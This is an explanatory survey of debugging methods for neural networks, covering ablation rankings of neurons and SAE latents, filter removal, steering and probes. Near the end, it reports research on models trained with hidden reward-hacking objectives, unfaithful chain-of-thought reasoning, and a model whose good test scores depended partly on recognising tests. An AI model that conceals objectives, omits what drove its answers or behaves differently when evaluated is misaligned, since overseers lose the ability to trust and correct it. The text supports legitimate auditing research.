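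The output score was the model's accuracy at comparing decimals. Monitor found a group of neurons associated with Bible verses, which suggested that the model was treating the numbers as verse references. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so such a model would put 9.11 above 9.8. Removing the Bible-verse neurons, which both tested the diagnosis and served as the repair, raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

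A gain of that size is good evidence that the neurons contribute to mistakes of this kind, but much weaker evidence that Bible verses are the reason. The same neurons might respond to any two whole numbers separated by punctuation, including software versions, dates and section numbers. Their descriptions would still mention the Bible if verses activated them most.

A fair test would remove the neurons while the model compares software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.8. If the neurons represent a general way of reading numbers that puts 9.11 after 9.8, removing them should make the model worse at comparing versions and better at comparing decimals. The test would also need matched controls, because the improvement on decimals could come from a broader change in the model's preferences, such as a new tendency to pick the shorter number.

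No later study appears to have repeated the Bible-verse ablation. The Bible explanation is hard to distinguish from the tokenization explanation, which *Numeracy in Large Language Models* still gave in 2026, because a larger last token is also a larger verse number. Sandoval found that the model compares 8.7 and 8.12 correctly, which counts against both explanations. The Bible explanation could still hold if the neurons are less active on 8.12, but nobody seems to have checked this, although it would be easy to do.

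Sandoval studied the same model and cites Monitor, but tested other neurons. He picked eight in layers 7 to 15 that were more active in a failing prompt format than in a working one. Steering them towards their values in the working format didn't correct the answer. Only one of the eight differed meaningfully between the formats, so the failure is weak evidence about neurons in general. Replacing whole layers made the model produce gibberish.

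The paper's inconsistencies make it a weak basis for rejecting Monitor's explanation. Sandoval writes that his layer-10 attention transplant works on 80 percent of the number pairs he tried, but his table shows the mistake in two of five pairs and a repair in only one. He says in one place that the repair needs all 32 attention heads in the layer, and in another that any eight even-numbered heads are enough. An appendix gives a "Q: ... A:" prompt as its example of the working format, but this format always fails in the main text. An independent replication should first establish which prompts produce the mistake.

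In one encouraging anecdote, a commenter on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' announcement of the lab, used Monitor to investigate why Llama counted no Rs in "berry". The active neurons included groups for currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the commenter switched those groups off, the model correctly answered that there were two. One prompt isn't enough to tell whether this fixed the underlying fault or just happened to change the answer, particularly as anyone experimenting with such a tool will try several groups and remember the one that worked.

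*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Monitor, presents a more systematic method. It uses gradients to trace how neurons affect the output, and reports that neurons can give as sparse an account of a model's computation as SAE latents do. Ranking neurons this way in the decimals case could show whether the Bible-verse neurons really stand out among the thousands that Monitor's user would otherwise have to judge by theme.

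### Removing filters from image classifiers

A ResNet-50 image classifier misclassified a picture of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard. Shah and colleagues corrected the error in 2024 by removing three of the network's 22,720 filters. Their editing method, COAR-EDIT, uses the correct-class margin as its output score, so a positive score means the classifier is right.

COAR's regression gives every filter a weight for each image. COAR-EDIT compares these weights on the target images T, which the investigator wants to change, with those on reference images R, which should stay the same:

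τ = (mean weight on T − mean weight on R) / √(variance on T / number in T + variance on R / number in R)

τ is the statistic from a two-sample t-test. To raise the margin on the target images, COAR-EDIT removes the filters with the most negative τ.

Suppose the denominator of τ is 0.1. A filter with a mean weight of −0.5 on the target images and 0 on the reference images gets a τ of −5, and removing it should help the targets without affecting anything else. A filter with a mean weight of 0 on the targets and 0.5 on the reference images also gets −5, but removing it would do nothing for the targets and damage the rest. It therefore makes sense to check the two means as well as the ranking, and to test each edit on images that were not used to make it.

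Shah and colleagues tested their edits on other images. The pen correction left the average margin on the training and validation sets unchanged. The images it affected most, whether it helped or hurt, were of pens and similar objects.

The researchers could correct each misclassified image in the validation set with a separate edit, at a median loss of no more than 0.2 percent in overall accuracy. But the ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so a loss of 0.2 percentage points means about 100 more errors, which is a lot for correcting one image. Edits aimed at a whole group of errors make more sense.

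| Target | Filters removed | Accuracy on the target before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forget" chain-link fences | 8 | 66% | 20% |
| Worst group in Waterbirds | 210 | 64% | 83% |
| Worst group in CelebA | 26 | 47% | 85% |
| Images with a planted trigger | 25 | 37% | 84% |

The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. Most of the waterbirds appear over water, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background and then fail on a waterbird over land. Removing 210 filters fixed much of this problem without lowering average accuracy.

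In the usual CelebA task, a classifier detects blond hair in portraits of celebrities, and blond men are rare. The edit for CelebA improved accuracy on the worst group more, but lowered overall test accuracy by 5 percent. The edited classifier spreads its mistakes more evenly between groups, which may or may not be worth the increase in total mistakes.

Each of these two edits used only 20 labelled training images per group, but an investigator would still need a lot of computation. At the 100,000 forward passes per image that Shah and colleagues used for their ResNet-50 regressions, four groups of 20 images would take eight million passes.

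The planted trigger is the best test of the diagnosis because Shah and colleagues knew the cause in advance. They added a blue square to half of the airplane images in a training set. The resulting classifier, a smaller ResNet-18, was 89 percent accurate on ordinary test images and 37 percent accurate with the square added. COAR-EDIT used ten pairs of images, with and without the square, to pick 25 filters to remove. Removing them raised accuracy with the square to 84 percent and changed accuracy without it by at most 1 percentage point.

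The other edits lack this kind of confirmation. Removing three filters corrects the classification of the pen image, but it doesn't explain what those filters detected or why they contributed to the label "keyboard". The repair can work without a diagnosis, but it's then hard to predict where else it will cause errors.

Shah and colleagues doubt that removing components is the most effective way to edit a model, and suggest combining their attributions with fine-tuning. BLOCK-EM similarly uses a list of important components to guide training, but chooses them differently.

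### When a person decides what to remove

COAR-EDIT needs at least a few images from the groups on which the classifier fails. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for cases where the investigator has no such examples.

One example is a classifier that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. All the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women. The classifier can do well on this data by detecting gender, but it will then mistake female professors for nurses and male nurses for professors. Because gender and profession always match in the training data, it can't be used to determine which one the classifier should detect.

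SHIFT takes the classifier's output as the score and uses gradients to estimate each SAE latent's effect on it. A person then reads the texts that activate the top latents and decides which of those latents are irrelevant to the task. Finally, SHIFT sets the irrelevant latents to zero.

| Latent | Estimated effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "She" and "her" | 1.6 | Remove |
| Hospitals and patients | 1.1 | Keep |
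| Women's first names | 0.5 | Remove |
| Caring for relatives | 0.4 | Unclear |

Here the ranking shows which latents are worth reading about, but not which are legitimate. Removing the top two would remove the best evidence about the profession along with the evidence about gender. For the last latent, the person debugging the model has to judge whether caring for relatives is evidence about someone's work or mostly a stand-in for being a woman.

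Marks and colleagues tested the edited classifier on biographies in which gender and profession varied independently. It relied less on gender and identified professions more accurately than before the edit, which supports the diagnosis.

However, they had deliberately built the problem into the training data, and gender is easy to recognise in a list of texts. The method depends on the person interpreting each latent correctly and on the dictionary representing the two concepts with separate latents. If a latent for hospitals also encodes some information about gender, keeping it leaves part of the problem in place, while removing it discards information the classifier needs.

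The comparison by Vetter and colleagues gives some independent support for involving a person, since latents that people chose by description induced misalignment far more often than random ones from the same ranking. But their task was different, and four out of five of the chosen latents still failed.

Marks later worked with Casademunt and others on concept ablation fine-tuning (2025), which removes unwanted concepts while a model trains, so that the model learns the task without them. Vetter and colleagues list this method among the proposed defences against emergent misalignment. Like SHIFT, it requires someone to identify the unwanted concepts beforehand.

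## What rankings miss and how they compare with other debugging methods

An ablation ranking can't explain failures caused by something missing or by a mistake the model made much earlier. Even when a ranking finds the cause, the location it identifies can be a poor place to fix it.

### When there is nothing to remove

Suppose a model says that 2100 will be a leap year because it learned that every fourth year is one but never learned the exception for most century years. A ranking would put latents for "divisible by four" at the top. Ablating them would probably stop the wrong answer, but it would also break the model's correct answers about 2096 and 2104. The fault is the missing exception, which no ablation can reveal because the model has no feature for it.

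Sometimes the model has the feature it needs but doesn't activate it. A large gradient can reveal such a feature, as can a comparison with a similar prompt that the model gets right.

Mathematics may offer a real case of a missing feature. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied long solutions in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign but made no other errors. They found a direction in the residual stream for "write a minus" and subtracted it at the layers that wrote the sign. In Llama-3.3-70B's determinant calculations, this flipped 35 percent of the minus signs in faulty solutions and 95 percent of those in correct solutions, and left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged.

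The direction appears to represent "minus" without distinguishing a wrong minus from a right one. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether another direction makes that distinction. If none does, the model has no internal signal of the mistake to strengthen.

Information can also be lost before the layer that the ranking covers. Suppose a program shortens a contract to fit a model's input limit and cuts the clause on notice periods. The model then guesses 30 days, and the top-ranked latents represent typical contracts. Those latents produced the guess, but the program caused the error. The same thing can happen inside a model if layer 8 has the relevant detail and layer 16 no longer does, since a ranking at layer 20 shows only how the model produced its answer without that detail. Training a probe for the detail at each layer can show roughly where it was lost, although a probe can also fail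 because the model stores the detail in a form the probe can't detect.

### Causes spread over many dimensions

A ranking can be accurate about each latent and still be useless as an explanation when many latents each contribute a little. If 3,000 latents each add 0.0005 to the wrong answer's score, they add 1.5 in total, but removing the top 100 lowers the score by only 0.05. Small measurement errors will also decide which latents make the top 100.

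Rankings of individual latents may miss what determines a model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80 percent of the time when it assigns its answers a probability of 80 percent. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, removed 300 SAE latents one at a time and found that the average change in calibration error was 0.0125 percentage points. Steering with the 50 to 300 latents that ranked highest by ablation effect didn't help, and with the top 128, both accuracy and calibration got slightly worse.

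A small network trained on the whole activation vector did much better. On a set of general-knowledge questions with Mistral-7B, it raised accuracy from 61.3 percent under ordinary prompting to 64.2 percent and cut calibration error from 18.5 to 3.3 points. Miao and colleagues conclude that information about correctness is spread across many dimensions.

That conclusion is plausible, but the two methods weren't compared on equal terms. The trained network reads the activations and then adjusts the answer probabilities directly, so it shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. It also learned from thousands of labelled questions. The 300 latents were chosen from dictionaries with at least 16,384 entries, based on how often they were active and how well they correlated with correctness, so latents with larger effects may not have been tested.

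Even when a representation is compact, the mechanism behind it can be spread across several components. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines how a model updates a stored state in two small algebraic systems. In both, one or two directions were enough to edit the state. In one system, cutting a single attention connection removed 94 percent of the edit's effect on the next step. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24 percent, and a route made of four connections accounted for 68.7 percent. Ranking single components in the second system would reveal only a fraction of the mechanism.

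If the score falls gradually as more latents are removed, with no sharp drop, more ablations are unlikely to help. Retraining or a learned correction is then a better use of time.

### Mistakes made many steps earlier

In one solution that Agarwal and colleagues studied, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated a determinant as 323 instead of 83. It had written a minus where it needed a plus, and every later step was correct arithmetic on the wrong expression. A ranking computed at the token "323" would therefore mostly list latents that worked correctly.

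The ranking has to start from the wrong sign, and finding it took a lot of work. Three automated judges selected solutions in which only a sign was wrong and passed unclear cases to a person. An annotator then marked the exact character in each solution, which ran to about 4,000 characters in full. The researchers replayed each solution exactly as the model had written it and intervened only at the marked position.

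Rankings are harder to use for debugging agents, because a mistake can occur many steps before the bad output. If an agent books the wrong flight because it misread a date 40 steps earlier, the top-ranked latents at the booking step will probably be the ones involved in reading the date from its notes, not the ones behind the original misreading. An investigator can correct the notes at different points, let the agent continue from each one, and see which correction leads to the right booking. This narrows the search to a single step before anyone computes a ranking.

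Some long tasks have no typical point of failure. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 50 steps without a mistake only about 61 percent of the time. One run may fail at step 7 and the next at step 31, for unrelated reasons, so a ranking averaged over the failed runs would not describe any of them.

### The training data behind a mechanism

Two late layers in Qwen push towards a minus sign whether the model is writing a plus or a minus. Agarwal and colleagues found that one of them already did this in the base model, so chat training can't be the original source. They suspect the bias comes from ordinary mathematical writing, where negative numbers have a sign and positive numbers usually don't.

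They haven't tested which training data produced the fault, and a ranking couldn't determine it, because many different training sets could produce the same two layers. Preventing the fault in the next model requires knowing which data produced it, and that takes either an analysis of the data or another training run.

### Finding a behaviour and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best place to change a behaviour is where the model produces it. The tests used facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

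To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, the hide-and-restore procedure that Li and Janson later modified. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", adding noise to the subject cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring the original activations at certain layers brings back most of that probability, and those layers presumably carry the fact.

To change a fact, they mainly used ROME, a method that rewrites one weight matrix in a chosen layer so that the model gives a specified false answer. They scored the result as

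rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.51 gives a score of 0.5. They edited 652 facts at up to nine different layers and compared the scores with the tracing results for the same fact and layer.

Tracing barely helped predict which edits would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the edit success scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

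These percentages overstate the result. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from its poor score at the last layer, and there was little left for tracing to explain. But the finding also held when Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They got similar results when they located facts by setting activations to zero, which is much closer to an ablation ranking than tracing is.

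They suggest this happens because an edit in one layer can override information that the model adds in others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, tracing would correctly identify where GPT-J carries a fact but would not show where an edit would work best. They caution that their evidence covers only simple factual prompts and models no larger than GPT-J.

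### Replies to Hase

The trouble may lie in judging importance by the final output. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that this approach favours components that turn a fact into an answer, and that many facts share these components. Editing them can hide a fact while leaving it in the model. The team instead looked for the layers that retrieve the fact. For questions about athletes, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the athlete's sport rose quickly.

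They then fine-tuned only those layers in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new answers held up better than those from edits located by final output when the question was changed to multiple choice, and retraining on half of the edited facts was less likely to bring back the other half. Edits located by output often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which agrees with Hase. An ordinary ablation ranking is also based on the output, so the same criticism applies to it. Ranking latents by their effect on an intermediate result, such as a probe's prediction of the athlete's sport, would be one way to avoid this problem.

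Nobody knows exactly where a normal model stores a fact, so when a targeted edit fails, it's hard to tell whether the location was wrong or didn't matter. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location themselves. They trained models on details of invented people, split into six groups, and training on each group could change only its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. Existing methods for making models forget mostly missed the right weights, and attacks could recover the details. A simple method applied to the right weights erased the details and resisted the attacks.

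This is good evidence that location matters when it is known precisely. But the details were deliberately put into random, scattered weights, and ordinary training may not confine facts to specific weights in this way. LACUNA also cites *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that success at forgetting doesn't depend on targeting the weights that current localization methods select. Both findings can be true if those methods select the wrong weights.

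The mechanism can also move during retraining. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, identified 800 weight matrices that mattered for a task and fine-tuned only those. On arithmetic, this worked better than updating the whole model but no better than updating 800 matrices chosen at random. They found more movement in attention than in the blocks of neurons, and think localization looks more successful for facts because facts depend more on the neurons.

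Their direct test only weakly supports that idea, with small differences in the predicted direction. When they made a model forget biology knowledge, the located matrices scored 0.736 for forgetting, against 0.716 for random ones. For copying a repeated pattern, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952. Matrices located after an ordinary fine-tuning run were a better guide for arithmetic, but locating them this way requires training the model once first. A similar problem occurred in BLOCK-EM, where misalignment returned through latents that the penalty didn't cover.

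### Steering at the located layers

Steering changes activations but not weights, so the repair can't move the mechanism. Agarwal and colleagues still found large differences between models. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into logits as if that layer were the last, to find the layer where the written sign had its largest lead. The table shows how often that layer was in the last quarter of the network for determinant errors, and how many wrongly written minus signs changed when they subtracted the minus direction.

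| Model | Errors with a late peak, determinants | Signs flipped, determinants | Signs flipped, integrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% |

A random direction of the same size flipped one sign in 923 attempts, so the effect in the first four models is real. Phi-4 had the highest share of late peaks and hardly responded. About 15 of its late layers contributed to the sign. On determinants, the sign it wrote led the alternative by a median of 17.8 logits, and ablating the 15 layers that contributed most reduced that lead by only 1.34 logits.

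The localization here is coarse, since the last quarter of Llama is 20 layers. A model's preference for its next token will also often be strongest near the output, whatever the task. Four of the five models peaked late even on simple subtraction, which they nearly always got right. The experiment shows that a rough location doesn't predict control, which is a weaker claim than the title's.

The paper also suggests that steering works on layers that always push toward the same sign and fails on layers that amplify a sign that is already set. But Llama, the clearest amplifier of the five, had the highest flip rate on integrals. The size of Phi-4's lead and the number of layers involved seem like better explanations.

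The opposite mismatch can also occur, where removing a redundant latent has little effect but strengthening it has a large one. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses steering in both directions for this reason, but acknowledges that steering pushes the model into states it wouldn't normally reach.

The choice of location still matters. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), steering Gemma2-9B at selected activations gave an average accuracy of 83.96 percent on reasoning and maths questions, against 79.08 percent for randomly chosen ones. A cruder method, picking the activations that differed most between contrasting examples, gave 83.12 percent, which captured over four fifths of the improvement over random choice. It makes sense to use a ranking to choose a few places to intervene, then test the repair at other layers.

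### Do explanations help people find faults?

Researchers first tested whether explanations expose a model's faults on heat maps that show which pixels influenced an image classifier. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted different kinds of fault in classifiers and examined the resulting maps. The maps could reveal that a model relied on the background of a picture, but they didn't reliably identify mislabelled training examples. Some methods gave much the same map after the researchers randomized the upper layers' weights. People asked to judge whether a model was defective mostly ignored the maps and looked at the model's predictions.

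That study's success with backgrounds depended partly on knowing what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested users who didn't know the planted cue. The explanations were ineffective for these users, particularly when the cue was hard to see, such as a slight blur. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it didn't. These studies are old and concern pixels, so they don't measure how useful a ranking of latents would be. But few studies of latent rankings include the same test, in which a person who doesn't know the fault tries to find it with and without the tool.

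SAEs have done worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that a linear probe on the raw activations detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of data. Probes restricted to about 20 SAE latents worked on familiar data but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority.

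In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison across 113 classification datasets, including conditions that ought to favour SAEs, such as few examples and noisy labels. SAE latents sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. The latents did help to uncover faulty labels and misleading patterns in the data, but the researchers found that simpler methods could do that too.

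Both studies tested whether SAEs are good at detecting a named concept. Debugging usually starts without a name for the problem, so the results are only indirect evidence against using SAEs to explain a failure. They are strong evidence against training an SAE just to monitor something a probe could detect.

### Blind audits

A more realistic test is to hide a fault in a language model and ask people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One invented flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

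Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. Their methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and it failed. This shows that deeper access helped, but not how much the SAEs contributed, because every successful team could also search the data. A fifth team with the data but not the weights would have been informative.

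*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger successor in which an AI agent investigates 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The agent did best with tools that use another model to write many varied prompts for the one under investigation. Tools that examine the model's internals helped in some cases. Several tools that gave useful evidence on their own didn't improve the agent's results, either because it rarely used them or because it couldn't separate the useful evidence from the noise. A long list of latents with vague descriptions seems particularly likely to make that separation difficult.

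### What the alternatives need

| Method | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Permission to run the model | Which part of the input does the failure depend on? |
| Reading the chain of thought | Visible reasoning | At which written step did the answer go wrong? |
| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples | Can this information be read at this layer? |
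| Training-data attribution | Weights, training data and a lot of computation | Which training examples made this answer more likely? |
| Importance ranking | Weights, and a dictionary for SAE latents | Which dimensions does this answer depend on? |

Changing the prompt is usually the best place to start. Sandoval tried several prompt formats and found, without needing a ranking, that the decimal mistake depended on the format. Changing the prompt is also often the easiest fix, although the fault stays in the model and can return with different wording.

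The natural way to find a sign error in a long calculation is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. But this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint planted in the prompt, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A ranking is more useful when the written reasoning looks fine but the answer is wrong.

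A probe needs much less preparation than an SAE, but someone has to decide what to look for. It also shows only what can be read from the model's activations. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) tests whether the direction a probe reads can change the model's behaviour, by adding that direction to the activations at different stages of training. Its subtitle states the conclusion that representations "Become Readable Before They Become Causal".

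Training-data attribution covers the question about origins that a ranking leaves open. One version, influence functions, estimates how an output score f would change if a training example z counted slightly more:

influence of z on f ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to the model's weights, ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example, and H is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves. A positive value means that giving the example more weight would raise the score. For a language model, H is far too large to invert exactly, so researchers use approximations. The most reliable check is to retrain without the suspect data. The method also doesn't show which internal features the examples changed, so an investigator might need both this method and an importance ranking to trace a fault from the data through the model to the wrong answer.

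Ranking SAE latents requires a trained SAE, which can take a lot of computation to produce. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, took more than a fifth as much computation to produce as GPT-3 took to train. People who use a public SAE don't need to repeat that training, but someone with a new or private model might have to train their own.

### The case for rankings

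The best argument for rankings is that they can suggest an explanation nobody had thought to test. Prompts and probes mostly test ideas the investigator already has. When Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked latents for two different failures, they didn't expect the same "provocative" latent to rank first for both. Monitor's users probably wouldn't have suspected that Bible verses were causing a mistake about decimals. Neither explanation is proven, but both led to experiments that someone could run.

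Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs on these grounds in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They argue that most of the negative results concern known concepts, where a method trained on labelled examples has an obvious advantage.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes a case where a ranked list of features changed how researchers interpreted a model's behaviour. They ranked SAE features by how much more active they became over the course of training, measured on prompts meant to test for misbehaviour. Several of the features that grew most were related to fake or suspicious content and to tests of AI systems. Suppressing such features made the model misbehave more often in some of the tests. This intervention, rather than the ranking, provided the causal evidence that the model's good scores depended partly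 on representations of being tested.

A surprising suggestion is valuable only if it holds up when tested, and the published examples are mostly successes. Nobody reports how many top-ranked latents didn't help explain a failure, or how long it took to rule them out. A fair trial would give two groups of investigators the same failures and the same amount of time, give only one group a ranking, and count how many faults each group correctly diagnosed.
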